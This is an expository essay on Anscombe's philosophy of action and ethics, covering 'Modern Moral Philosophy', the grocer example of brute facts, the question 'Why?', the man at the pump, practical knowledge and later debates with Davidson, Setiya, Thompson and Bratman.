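# Philosophical psychology and moral action: does ethics need an account of intention, motivation and agency?

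## What did Anscombe say moral philosophy was missing?

Philosophical psychology is the analysis of the concepts people use to describe what someone does and why, such as action, intention, wanting and pleasure. It is a branch of philosophy and proceeds by argument and example. A philosopher working in it asks what it is to keep a promise intentionally, whereas an experimental psychologist might measure how often people keep promises when nobody is watching.

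In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), a nineteen-page article, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) argued that her colleagues should stop doing ethics until they understood action and intention better. The article made it a live question whether ethics needs an account of them. A few months earlier she had published a short book, *Intention*. Rachael Wiseman notes in her bibliographical guide, *G. E. M. Anscombe*, that Donald Davidson, who later wrote influentially on the same subject, called the book the most important work on action since Aristotle.

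### Oxford in the 1950s

Anscombe taught at Somerville College, Oxford. She was a pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein and a Catholic, and both facts matter to the article. She learned from Wittgenstein a method that Wiseman, in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret*, calls grammatical enquiry. It involves describing in detail how people use a word in their lives, and being suspicious of the picture philosophy has attached to it. Her religion taught that some acts, such as choosing to kill the innocent, are forbidden, whatever the consequences of refusing.

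Her Oxford colleagues did not think any act was out of the question in that way. Sergio Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on the Philosophy of Psychology as Propaedeutic to Moral Philosophy*, identifies the two schools she meant. W. D. Ross held that rightness is an objective property of acts, but that a weightier duty can override the duty not to kill the innocent. The school that came into fashion after him held, in her summary, that "good" expresses the speaker's favourable attitude and does not describe anything. R. M. Hare, its best-known member, taught that people choose their own moral principles. On this view, one man could choose never to kill the innocent and another could choose otherwise, and nobody could tell either of them that he was mistaken.

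Anscombe's quarrel with Oxford moral philosophy began in public. In 1956 she protested against Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, and in February 1957 she asked on BBC radio whether Oxford moral philosophy corrupted the young. She answered that it did not, because the young had already picked up the same ideas at home. Over the next seven weeks *The Listener* printed fifteen letters, four of them hers. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, traces the problem that shaped Anscombe's book to a letter from P. H. Nowell-Smith. He pointed out that she wanted to judge acts by their nature and not by their consequences, and asked how she told the two apart. If a man signs an order, and some people die while others are saved, which of these is his act? Anscombe admitted that the difficulty was "colossal" and replied that she lectured on such problems under the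 heading of philosophy of psychology. She was giving those lectures that term, and they became *Intention*.

### The three theses

*Modern Moral Philosophy* opens with three claims. The first is that philosophers should lay moral philosophy aside, at least "until we have an adequate philosophy of psychology". The second is that they should give up the concepts of moral obligation and moral duty, and the special moral sense of "ought", if this is psychologically possible. The third is that the differences among the well-known English moral philosophers from Henry Sidgwick, in the later nineteenth century, to Anscombe's own day matter little.

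Anscombe's attack on "ought" comes first here because it changes what her other two claims mean. She accepts the everyday use of the word. A machine ought to have oil, since it runs badly without it, and in the same sense a man ought not to cheat his grocer. She objects to the use of "ought" in some contexts to give an absolute verdict, like a court's verdict of guilty. Aristotle had words for the villain and for the unjust or disgraceful act, but no general word for "wrong". On her account, the absolute sense came from Christianity, which took its ethics from the Torah and taught people to think of vice as something a divine law forbids. Over many centuries, legal terms such as "bound", "permitted" and "excused" entered ordinary speech. When someone who believes in the lawgiver says there is an obligation not to commit injustice, they add to calling the act unjust that the law forbids it.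 Without the lawgiver, she argues, the word still sounds solemn but has lost its content. It is as if people had abolished and forgotten criminal law and the criminal courts but still called one another criminals with special feeling.

Anscombe argues that one "morally ought" sentence cannot be inferred from another, even though it looks as if it can. "All men are φ, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is φ" has a valid form, but nobody has inferred anything until a real predicate replaces φ. She thinks "morally ought", like φ, is not a real predicate. She advises naming the vice instead, by asking whether an act is unjust or untruthful, and says the answer will sometimes be clear at once.

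Simon Blackburn took all this to be a version of the old claim that if God is dead, everything is permitted. Cremaschi counters with the answer of Anscombe's daughter, Mary Geach, that on Anscombe's view nobody needs to believe in divine law to know what a good human being is or which virtues such a person has. The article supports Geach, since Anscombe says in it that one can do ethics without the moral "ought" and cites Aristotle as proof.

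Anscombe claimed that the English moralists hardly differ because, she thought, they all left open the possibility that it could be right to procure the conviction of an innocent person if enough depended on it. She traced this shared fault to Sidgwick, who counted every foreseen consequence of a voluntary act as intended, and she coined the word "consequentialism" for the view that resulted.

Onora O'Neill (2004), who had been Anscombe's student, remarks in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* that the connections between the three claims are not immediately obvious. One connection concerns vocabulary. If philosophers give up "morally wrong", they can still call a man who cheats his grocer "unjust", but they will eventually have to explain what is so bad about being unjust. Since they can no longer answer that it is morally wrong, their explanation has to come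 from an account of people and what they do.

### What "philosophy of psychology" covers

Anscombe did not explain the phrase "philosophy of psychology". Cremaschi notes that Wittgenstein had used it as a heading in his notebooks, and that in *Intention* she speaks instead of "philosophical psychology", which sounds to him more like the scholastic tradition. She certainly did not mean experimental work. O'Neill recalls that she was markedly hostile to it in the early 1960s, and gives a fair list of what the phrase covered: action, intention, voluntariness, wanting, pleasure, weakness of will, self-control, and perhaps virtue and flourishing. Anscombe's own list is shorter. Near the end of "Modern Moral Philosophy", she recommends banishing ethics from our minds entirely and investigating "action", "intention", "pleasure" and "wanting". She expected other concepts to come up, and thought philosophers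 might eventually reach "virtue" and begin some sort of study of ethics with it.

Anscombe includes pleasure among the four because Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had built a moral theory on it without noticing that it is a difficult concept. She says that philosophers since John Locke had taken pleasure to be an internal impression, something like a sensation. But people explain what they do by saying that it was a pleasure, and others find the explanation sufficient. It is unclear why a sensation should be able to explain an action in this way. If pleasure were an internal impression, she thinks, it would be superficial to make it the point of what people do. Aristotle did find the concept hard, but he ended up with what Anscombe calls "sheer babble" because he wanted pleasure to be both the same as the activity one enjoys and different from it.

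Anscombe comes to the concept of wanting through David Hume's challenge to explain how philosophers pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. She considers a similar step, from "is" to "needs". A plant needs a certain environment, in that it will not flourish without it. This is true whether or not anyone cares about the plant, but it will affect what a gardener does only if he wants the plant to flourish. A person can fail to want something he judges he needs himself, but he could not go through life never wanting anything he judged he needed. Anscombe locates the puzzle in wanting, whereas Hume's readers had located it in the word "needs", as though the word itself had to supply a motive for acting. So philosophers must have an account of wanting before they can say how a truth about what people need bears on what they do.

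Anscombe probably did not mean a definition by an "adequate" account. Hlobil and Nieswandt write in *On Anscombe's Philosophical Method* that she usually asks what some familiar thing is, shows that the ready answers are trivial or incoherent, and then argues that the concept cannot be translated or analysed. She did not expect to have necessary and sufficient conditions for intentional action, so she was probably not asking philosophers to find them before returning to ethics.

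### From the unjust man to the concept of action

Anscombe brings up action and intention in her argument for laying ethics aside. The argument takes only about a paragraph, and each step requires something that the next would have to supply.

1. Ethics has to explain why being unjust makes a person bad, or makes an act bad. A proof of this would need a positive account of justice as a virtue.
2. That account has to say what sort of trait a virtue is in general, and how having the trait is connected with the acts that display it. Anscombe classes this as a problem of conceptual analysis and not of ethics, and she thinks that Aristotle himself did not make the relation clear.
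3. To say how a virtue relates to actions, one needs an account of what a human action is at all, and of how the agent's motive and intentions affect its description as "doing such-and-such".
4. To give that, one needs an account of motive, intention and the other concepts it uses.

The third step leads outside ethics. A customer who pays his grocer three weeks late may have forgotten, hoped the grocer would forget, or kept the money to buy medicine for a child. The payment is equally late in each case, but what he was doing in those three weeks differs, and so does what the delay reveals about him. To explain justice as a character trait, we have to say which of these a just man might do, and that requires some view of how a man's purpose bears on what he is doing.

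The first step looks weaker, because it is unclear why the explanation should appeal to a virtue. A utilitarian would say that cheating is bad because it causes harm, and a Kantian would say that the cheat acts on a principle he could not want everyone to follow. As Cremaschi notes, a reader may even wonder why there has to be a proof that an unjust man is bad, and Anscombe says only that present-day philosophy requires an explanation. Her objections to the utilitarian and the Kantian come elsewhere in the article, in her complaints about pleasure and about descriptions. The case for putting philosophical psychology first therefore rests on both the four steps above and the charge that the rival theories need it too.

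Anscombe also does not tell people to suspend moral judgement in the meantime. She declines to argue with anyone who thinks, in advance, that it is an open question whether to have an innocent man judicially executed; she says "he shows a corrupt mind". Only the explanation has to wait, and Cremaschi doubts that Anscombe herself was clear whether "at any rate until" meant some day or never.

### Actions under descriptions

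Any one act has many true descriptions. In her reply to Nowell-Smith, Anscombe imagined an act that is at once sending chocolates through the post, poisoning one's aunt and securing a legacy. If instead someone else had poisoned the chocolates and the niece who posted them didn't know, she would have sent chocolates intentionally and poisoned her aunt unintentionally in a single act. Whether she acted intentionally depends on which description we mean. Philosophers therefore say that an act is intentional *under a description*. The same is true of much else that people say about acts. O'Neill observes that people consent to what others do, and hold each other responsible for it, under some descriptions and not others.

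Anscombe used this point against the two most admired modern theories. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that they could will as a law for everybody. Anscombe says he was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him that one could relevantly describe a lie as anything but a lie. Yet a man who lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding acts both on "I will tell a lie when it suits me" and on "I will mislead a murderer to save his victim". He could hardly will the first as a law for everybody, but he might well will the second. Kant's rule therefore gives two verdicts on the same act, and Anscombe calls it useless until someone stipulates what counts as a relevant description.

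Mill's view has a similar problem. As Anscombe reads him, an agent whose proposed act falls under a single principle that utility supports should follow that principle, and should calculate consequences only where no principle applies or several conflict. Suppose a woman takes a loaf from a shop to feed her son. Her act can be described as stealing or as feeding a hungry child, and utility supports a principle about each. With a little ingenuity, almost any act that falls under one such principle can be described so that it falls under several, so the agent would almost always have to calculate consequences. O'Neill suspects that this is why Anscombe thought modern moral philosophy slides so readily into consequentialism. If nobody can say which description gives an act's character, the act can be judged only by its results. Anscombe does not make this argument explicitly.

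O'Neill's reply has two parts. First, she argues that if the multiplicity of descriptions is a problem, it is a problem for everyone except radical particularists who claim to judge acts without looking at descriptions. Aristotelians too have to decide whether to call an act cowardly or prudent, and people who argue about abortion or civil war are often arguing over which true description to use. Later philosophers on both sides have tried to explain how people recognise which features of a situation matter morally. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, supposes that people learn "rules of moral salience" in childhood, which alert them to the features that call for moral thought. John McDowell, who is closer to Anscombe, speaks of a capacity to read situations correctly. O'Neill asks of both accounts what shows that the rules, or the person reading the situation, have picked out the right features.

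O'Neill also replies that the problem comes from taking the wrong point of view, that of a judge or spectator who has a finished act and looks for words that fit it. An agent hasn't acted yet, and has to find something to do that lives up to her principles. O'Neill stresses in *Normativity and Practical Judgement* (2007) that principles are indeterminate while acts are particular, so no principle can specify an act completely, and the agent needs judgement to find a way to act on the principle. Her collection *From Principles to Practice* (2018) has the same theme. She adds that agents never apply one principle at a time. A shopper choosing margarine has a budget, a spouse with tastes and a settled policy of not stealing, which together leave only a few options.

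A reviewer of O'Neill's collection *From Principles to Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews welcomes the remark about several principles but doubts the rest. He cannot see how "enacting" a principle differs from applying it, and does not find the distinction in Kant. He also thinks O'Neill is unfair to those who talk of reading a situation, because they mean that an agent imagines doing the proposed act in that situation and asks how it would look.

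O'Neill's point about many principles does weaken the charge of emptiness. An agent who must satisfy all her principles at once does not need to find the one description that counts, because any description under which her plan breaks a principle is a reason against it. But the question of descriptions remains, although it now applies to the plan instead of the finished act. If a doctor with bad news is thinking of saying "we will know more next week", she cannot use her principle of honesty to decide whether to say it until she knows whether it would be tact or deceit.

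Anscombe could have granted O'Neill's point about the Aristotelians. O'Neill presumes that Anscombe credited the older ethics with an adequate philosophy of psychology, but in the article Anscombe finds Aristotle unclear on how virtues relate to actions, says she is "not able to do" the philosophy required, and doubts that anyone in England can. She does claim that a few descriptions of an act settle whether it is unjust, whatever else is true of it. For example, it is unjust for a court to punish a man for something it knows he did not do, even if the punishment calms a mob. For most other cases she expects to proceed by examples. She says that whether a particular debtor's delay in paying a particular creditor is unjust depends on "what's reasonable", and that there is in principle no rule for deciding this.

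### The grocer

Anscombe explains how a description such as "unjust" applies to the facts in *On Brute Facts* (1958), a four-page paper of the same month, which she also summarises in the longer article. Hume had held that truth consists either in relations of ideas or in matters of fact. Anscombe imagines a customer who uses this claim against his grocer. The customer says it is a relation of ideas that twenty shillings make a pound, and a matter of fact that he ordered potatoes and that the grocer delivered them and sent a bill. But he argues that the statement that he *owes* the grocer money is neither, so it is not true, and the grocer must not move from an "is" to an "owes".

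The customer does owe the money, but his owing it consists in no fact beyond the ones he listed. It seems to follow that "he owes the grocer" either means only that some such facts hold or adds something non-factual to them. Anscombe responds by applying the same reasoning one level down, to the claim that the grocer *supplied* the potatoes. His supplying them consisted in having them carted to the house and left there. If the dilemma were sound, "supplied" would also have to be either shorthand for carting and leaving or a comment with something non-factual in it, and nobody wants to say either.

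So she describes the relation instead. The carting and leaving are *brute relative to* the description "he supplied potatoes", meaning that they are the plainer facts that make it true in a proper context. The ordering, the supplying and the bill are brute relative to "the customer owes him money". The debt is in turn one of the facts brute relative to other descriptions, such as "the customer is solvent". It is also one of a set of facts that would make the customer a bilker, someone who dodges paying what he owes. Bilking is a kind of dishonesty, or injustice. Anscombe has thus moved from facts about a delivery to a word for a vice in a few steps, each of which an honest shopkeeper would accept.

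None of the steps is a strict entailment. Suppose the customer placed the order as part of an amateur film, and the grocer was acting when he delivered the potatoes and sent the bill. All the listed facts hold but there is no debt, even if the customer later eats the potatoes because the grocer does not want them back. Or suppose the grocer had the potatoes carted and left, but arranged for a third party to take them away soon afterwards. Then he never supplied them. Anscombe says we cannot repair the inference by adding a clause that excludes films, third parties and so on, because for any special context one can imagine a further one that changes how we should describe it. For example, the film-makers might have agreed beforehand that orders placed on camera would count as real sales. A clause excluding "whatever would stop this from being a case of supplying" would be true, but it would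 be circular as an explanation of "supplying".

*On Brute Facts* ends with six features at least sometimes found in the relation between a higher description (A), such as "he owes the grocer", and a set of plainer facts (xyz).

- If A is true, some set of facts out of a range must hold, but one can only indicate the range roughly, by examples. There are many ways of running up a debt.
- A presupposes an institution, here buying and selling. The plainer descriptions may or may not presuppose it: "sending a bill" does, "supplying potatoes" does not.
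- A does not describe that institution, any more than "I gave him a shilling" describes the currency.
- Given the institution and xyz, A holds in normal circumstances. What "normal" means one can again convey only by examples, this time of exceptions.
- Whoever asserts A does not assert that circumstances are normal. But if someone asks him to justify A, then in normal circumstances xyz is justification enough, and no further fact verifies it.
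- If A entails some B, it does not follow that xyz entails B. That the grocer supplied the potatoes entails that they came into the customer's possession; that he had them carted and left does not. Carting and leaving *together with* normal circumstances, as far as supplying goes, does entail it.

The fifth keeps the open-ended exceptions from leading to scepticism. An unusual circumstance might always turn out to matter, but such circumstances "do not come into consideration without reason", so the grocer can send a reminder without first ruling out that the delivery was staged for a film.

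Jacob Sparks, in *Anscombe's Relative Bruteness*, reads this relation as a theory of how anyone can be justified in an ethical belief, given that people do not see wrongness as they see colours and that self-evident ethical truths are hard to believe in. Wiseman (2020), in *Anscombe on Brute Facts and Human Affairs*, holds that the relation reorients the philosophy of action itself, and examines whether that could give ethics its starting point. A remark in *On Brute Facts* suggests why it might. Anscombe says that intention does not make the difference between the sale and the film if one thinks of intention as purely interior. What ordinarily amounts to a sale is a sale unless a special context makes it something else. On this view, one finds out what a man is doing by looking at what happened and the practice it belongs to, not by looking for a private event behind his movements.

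### How far the grocer reaches

The journal *Analysis*, where *On Brute Facts* had appeared, later printed two three-page notes, *Miss Anscombe's Grocer* (1968) and *The Limitations of Miss Anscombe's Grocer* (1969). The example invites the objection that the grocer and his customer both live with buying and selling and agree about what makes a debt, while people who disagree about morality often have no such agreement. Two neighbours may accept every plain fact about a tenant who withholds rent from an extortionate landlord, yet disagree about whether this is injustice, because they differ over which facts count and what is normal. Even where everyone agrees that a man owes money, it does not follow that he should pay it today, before he buys medicine.

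Anscombe deliberately left a gap between owing and paying. She considers a customer who loses all his goods through no fault of his own and goes to prison. He cannot pay, but he still owes. To say that he owes is to describe how he stands with the grocer, not to instruct him to pay. When she moves from debt to bilking and injustice, she adds in brackets that none of this will affect what a man does unless he wants to commit or avoid injustice. She agrees with the critic who says that she has reached "owes" and "needs" but that nobody can get from there to "morally ought", because she thinks that phrase has no content to infer.

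The disagreeing neighbours are harder for her. She can say that one clear case, the grocer's, is enough to refute the general thesis that no statement of fact ever justifies a description like "owes" or "unjust". She can add that some injustices are as plain as the debt. But where people dispute which circumstances are exceptional, the relation between brute and less brute facts explains only the form of their dispute. It does not settle the dispute, so the grocer example cannot win an argument about rent strikes, and anyone who says that the rest depends on what is reasonable is admitting this.

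## What makes an action intentional?

Anscombe's case for laying ethics aside ended with a call for an account of motive and intention, part of which she had already tried to give. Anscombe (1957) begins *Intention* with three uses of the word. A woman may intend to write to her brother at the weekend, which is intention for the future. She may open a drawer with the intention of finding a stamp. And she may write the address intentionally while unintentionally smudging it with her sleeve.

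It is not obvious what these three have in common. The first can exist before she has done anything, while the third is a feature of something she is doing. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has several senses, as "bank" does, and Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, uses that comparison to explain why. River banks have nothing to do with lending, but a woman who intended to write at the weekend and is now writing is doing what she intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats finding the unity of the three as the main task for any theory of intention.

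The words that express an intention for the future can also express a prediction. "I am going to fail this exam", an example Speaks discusses, may be either, and the speaker's justification shows which it is. She might give evidence that she will fail, such as having failed every other exam in the course, or a reason for failing, such as wanting to annoy her parents. One cannot explain that difference without knowing what a reason for acting is. Anscombe therefore turned to intentional action first, although intention for the future looks like the natural place to begin because it seems to be purely a state of mind.

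Anscombe was wary of treating intention as purely interior, as she was in *On Brute Facts*, and wanted to consider first what a man physically does. Speaks finds this disappointing if her only ground is that we usually learn people's intentions by watching them, since physicists detect electrons by the blips on an instrument, but electrons don't consist of blips.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Speaks distinguishes this sense from two others. If someone asks why you think the cafeteria is serving chips, you might cite the sign outside, which is evidence. If someone asks why the lights went out, you might say that a fuse blew, which is a cause. But if someone asks why a man walked out of a lecture, you might say that he needed more coffee, which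 gives his reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social because it starts from a question people ask one another rather than from mental states.

This definition would be circular if we could only explain a reason for acting as the kind of reason that intentional actions have. Anscombe therefore identifies the relevant question "Why?" indirectly, by describing the answers a person can give to refuse it.

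One such answer is "I did not know I was doing that". A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is his neighbour's. The question then applies to his action under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing his neighbour's plank", as with the niece who unknowingly posted poisoned chocolates.

A person can also refuse the question by saying that the movement was involuntary. This again risks circularity, because "involuntary" is too close to "not intentional". Anscombe avoids the problem with the idea of knowledge without observation. People usually know where their limbs are without relying on any sign of it. You don't infer that your knee is bent from a tingle in it. Someone whose leg jerks as she drops off to sleep also knows without observation that it jerked, but she cannot know in that way what caused it. Anscombe can therefore define a class of involuntary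 movements without using the word "involuntary", as those which people know without observation but whose causes they cannot know in that way. Movements of the gut are involuntary too, but people do not know of them without observation, so the first refusal already covers them.

The third kind of refusal gives evidence or a mere cause. Evidence is easier to recognise than a cause. Suppose a woman says, "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." She knows without observation that she did it and what made her do it, so neither of the earlier tests excludes her case. Anscombe calls this "mental causality" and distinguishes it from having a reason. To separate the two, she has to look at answers that do give reasons. Some mention the future ("to catch the train"), some interpret the action ("out of friendship"), and some mention the past ("he killed my brother"). An answer of the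 last kind sounds like a cause, but the avenger must think of what happened to his brother as a harm, whereas someone startled by a bang need not think the bang good or bad. Anscombe admits that the distinction is not sharp in some cases. "I put it down because he told me to" could give either a reason or a cause.

A man who is asked why he is doodling during a telephone call and says "For no particular reason" has answered the question, just as someone who says "none" has answered the question of how many children he has. He would have refused the question if he had said that he didn't know he was drawing. But the answer does not always make sense. If a neighbour carries all his furniture into the garden at three in the morning and says he has no particular reason, we understand his words but cannot understand him. Anscombe adds that if this were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would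 be no such question and no intentional action. Nothing would then distinguish doodling from gasping, which people also know of without observation. Speaks doubts this, because he thinks that people who only ever acted idly might lack the concept of intentional action and still act intentionally.

He also condenses the refusals into the formula that someone acts intentionally when she knows without observation both what she is doing and why. He argues that this knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for acting intentionally. A dizzy person who falls may know without observation that she is falling and that dizziness is the cause, but she doesn't fall intentionally. A man who deceives himself may visit his aunt intentionally without knowing why, because he believes he goes out of affection when he goes for her money.

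The dizzy woman is less of a problem than she seems. Her case is like that of the woman with the cup, whom Anscombe excluded because "I was startled" does not give a reason. The self-deceived man is a more serious problem. He accepts the question "Why?", so his visit still counts as intentional, but he answers it wrongly. Anyone who keeps the criterion therefore has to give up the idea that the agent always knows the true answer. Speaks also doubts the order of explanation. It seems to him that I know without looking that I am walking to the refrigerator *because* I am doing it intentionally, and not the other way round. If Anscombe was not looking for necessary and sufficient conditions, as Hlobil and Nieswandt argue, this need not count against her, but then her criterion only identifies which actions are intentional, without explaining what makes them so.

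### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* quotes at length, is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison, whose effects nobody notices until it is too late to cure them. The leaders of a great state live in the house with their families, and these leaders are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner calculates that good men will come to power if the people in the house die, and he has told the man at the pump about his plan.

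If you ask this man why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household. Each answer describes something he is now doing and also gives his intention in doing the thing described before it. Anscombe labels the four descriptions A to D, and D, poisoning the household, is the intention with which he does each of the others.

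Anscombe counts one action here, not four. The wider descriptions are true of it because of the circumstances, such as the pipe leading to this house and the water being poisoned. The man is also wearing out the pump handle and contracting muscles he has never heard of, but these descriptions don't belong in the series, because he isn't filling the cistern *by* wearing out the handle and may not know that he is wearing it out. He doesn't have to recite the series to himself as he works. Anscombe says that she is describing an order, not something that goes on in the agent's mind.

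The example connects two of the three uses of "intention". Up to D, the intention *with* which the man moves his arm is a wider description of what he is doing intentionally. Beyond D, he might say that he is poisoning these people to bring good men to power, but nobody would say that he is installing a government as he pumps. His answer mentions something still to come, but it needs some connection with what he is doing now. On Anscombe's account, someone who does one thing in order that another should happen must treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as a reason to give up the claim that he is acting for that purpose. If the man agrees that the leaders' deaths would only bring worse men to power, and keeps pumping anyway, he is not pumping in order to bring in good ones.

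Suppose instead that someone merely pays the man to pump. He knows about the poison, but when asked about it he says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." His arm moves as before and the same people die, but the series now runs from moving his arm to pumping to filling the cistern, and then perhaps to earning his wage. Anscombe holds that his answer about the poison is not the kind that marks an action as intentional, so the man does not poison the household intentionally, although he cannot say that he didn't know.

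The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view of this case, that he poisons them intentionally without intending to. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since few people would accept "I didn't do it intentionally" from this man. But it has a serious drawback. It allows someone to do a thing intentionally without any intention of doing it, and so separates the uses of "intention" that Anscombe had joined. She can keep them together and still condemn him. If he doesn't poison the household intentionally, then poisoning them is no part of what he is trying to do, but he may still be to blame for it.

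Anscombe denies that the man at the pump can change his intention just by thinking "I am only earning my wages", because such a thought doesn't settle what he is doing. Speaks explains her reason: any words a man says to himself, such as "I hereby intend to be honest", he might also say as a joke. What the man would do in other circumstances is better evidence of his intention. If someone offered him the same wage to pump from a clean well and he insisted on the poisoned one, nobody would believe that he was only doing his job.

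### The shopper and the detective

The man at the pump can tell you what he is doing without looking. Anscombe meant this to hold not only of the movements of his arm, where it is easy to accept, but also of filling the cistern, painting a wall yellow or opening a window, which it seems one could know only by observation. She rejected the obvious solution, which is to say that the agent knows her intention directly but has to observe what happens at the window. Anscombe's formula was "I do what happens". Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, explains that if what I do is one thing and what happens is another, then the opening of the window is no longer something I do but an accidental result of my movements.

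Anscombe therefore has to explain how someone can know the same event in two ways. Her example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same. But suppose that both say "butter" and the bag contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake about what the man bought, and he corrects it by changing his list. The shopper has to go back to the shop, because there was nothing wrong with his list. His mistake, Anscombe says, is "not one of judgment but of performance".

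Anscombe thought that modern philosophers recognised only the detective's kind of knowledge, in which the facts come first and determine what one may say. *Practical knowledge*, the knowledge an agent has of what she is intentionally doing, is like the shopper's list. Philosophers usually explain the contrast by "direction of fit", as Frost (2012) observes. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. But this explains only how the two mistakes differ. An order also sets a standard that people can fail to meet, but it isn't knowledge of anything. She considered a comparison with orders herself and found it inadequate.

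Anscombe's later example of practical knowledge is a man who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders. He cannot see the site and gets no reports from it, so he has to imagine what stage the work has reached and what must come next. Anscombe admits that his imagination would have to be superhuman. Özaltun thinks that commentators have neglected this example. The man is the builder of this particular house, although others do the physical work, because he settles each step in the right order. If he were only thinking about how one might build a house, he could leave many points open. If he had to wait for a report to know what was happening, his knowledge would come too late to guide the work.

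Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, writes that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, follows Rosalind Hursthouse and Richard Moran in taking this to mean a *formal* cause, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A cause in the modern sense would instead set off the agent's movements. On the formal reading, what the agent takes herself to be doing, and why, supplies the descriptions under which her action is intentional. In Newstead's example, if Harry Truman had not reasoned that dropping the bomb would end the war quickly, he might still have dropped it, but his action would not have been intentional under the description "acting so as to end the war quickly".

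This reading explains why agents have a special authority about what they are doing, but it doesn't yet explain how they know that the action is actually happening. Newstead grants that success also depends on the world, and that before the event Truman knew only that he would have dropped a bomb if things went as he intended. Özaltun objects to Moran's version for this reason, arguing that it leaves practical knowledge with no bearing on whether anything gets done.

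Hanna Pickard suggests that people know what they are doing through a more ordinary source, body sense, which is the feeling of one's own limbs from the inside. But Newstead points out that this feedback takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, and a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she has any feedback. Body sense is also too narrow, because the teacher can know through it that her arm is moving, but not that she is writing out the homework.

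Paul Grice objected that if I may believe I am going to do something merely because I have decided to, without enough evidence that I will, then deciding is "licensed wishful thinking". On his view, I infer what I will do from what I want and what I know about my abilities. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that when people know how to do something, they may believe they will do it without prior evidence. That seems right about the shopper, who knows how to buy butter, and it doesn't extend to someone who decides to leap a chasm without knowing how. It also fits Anscombe's remark that a man's performance, under its more immediate descriptions, can only rarely differ from what he supposes. For example, we would have no reason to call something a shopping list if shoppers regularly came home with things that were not on it.

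### Ten carbon copies

In 1971 Donald Davidson described a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. Carbon paper copies by pressure, so the lowest sheets may stay blank, and the man does not know whether he is making all ten copies, though in fact he is. Davidson says that he may be making ten copies intentionally, even though all he knows is that he is trying. If Davidson is right, someone can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. Özaltun reports that this argument was so influential that philosophers for a while gave up trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

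Some defenders say that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and he knows that he is trying. But this implies that if he tries and the tenth sheet turns out blank, he has still done everything he intended, which he would be unlikely to accept.

Kieran Setiya proposed a weaker principle: whenever people act intentionally, there is *something* they do in the belief that they are doing it. The copier, for example, believes that he is writing and pressing hard. Speaks accepts the principle but notes that it no longer picks out which actions are intentional, as Anscombe's appeal to knowledge was meant to do. A man who flips a light switch may alert a burglar he knows nothing about. He believes that he is flipping the switch, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally. Setiya also suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that someone who forms an intention becomes more confident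 than she would otherwise be that she will do what she intends.

Michael Thompson's reply appeals to the grammar of "he is making ten copies". A woman is crossing the road even if a car hits her a moment after she leaves the kerb. In the same way, Thompson argues, the man is making ten copies, and knows that he is, even if the pressure proves too light this time. The reply works well if he can check the sheets and press harder on a second attempt, because a blank sheet is then only a setback in something he is still doing. It works less well if he has a single attempt and must hand over the sheets unseen. Then it is hard to say that he is making ten copies, rather than trying to, unless the marks are getting through, and he doesn't know whether they are.

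Limiting the copier's knowledge in this way also has the drawback of excluding practical knowledge of what one has completed. Thompson writes that "there is practical knowledge only when the thing is precisely NOT done", and Özaltun therefore counts this view among the more modest versions of Anscombe's claim. John McDowell insists that one has practical knowledge only if what one says one is doing is true in the ordinary way. That rules out knowledge of what is not happening, but it doesn't explain how the copier could know about the tenth sheet.

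### A state of mind, or an action under way

The carbon copies bear on what unites the three uses of "intention". In 1963 Davidson hoped to do without a separate state of intending. He thought that to give the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the action in terms of something she wants and a belief about how to get it. By 1978 he had changed his mind, because a person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. If she has that intention before she starts, there is no reason to deny that she still has it when she writes. Most philosophers have followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the simplest version of their view, an intention is a state of mind, and a person acts intentionally when she carries one out.

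Philosophers who treat intention as a mental state disagree about what sort of state it is. Davidson took it to be a judgement that the action is desirable without qualification, but a smoker can judge that he ought to stop and still intend to light another cigarette. J. David Velleman takes it to be a kind of belief about what one is going to do, which tends to make itself true because people are disposed to act as they expect to. That would explain why "I am going to do it" expresses an intention. But Velleman needs to explain why believing that I am going to trip over a step does not usually move me to trip.

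Michael Bratman regards intentions as plans. Planning lets people decide what to do before temptation arrives, and coordinate with others and with their own later selves. It works only if their intentions are consistent with one another and with their beliefs. Suppose a woman shoots at two targets at once, one with each hand, knowing that she cannot hit both. If she hits the left one, she hits it intentionally. If acting intentionally always involved intending to do that very thing, she must have intended to hit the left target and, since she treated them alike, the right one too. She would then have been irrational, because she intended two things she knew she could not both do, yet she seems sensible. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each. Hugh McCann objected that Bratman needs too many states that are nearly intentions, and that "with the intention of hitting it" now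 means different things in different cases. The plan theory is persuasive about intentions for the future, but it is less clear why someone who waves to a friend on the spur of the moment needs a plan.

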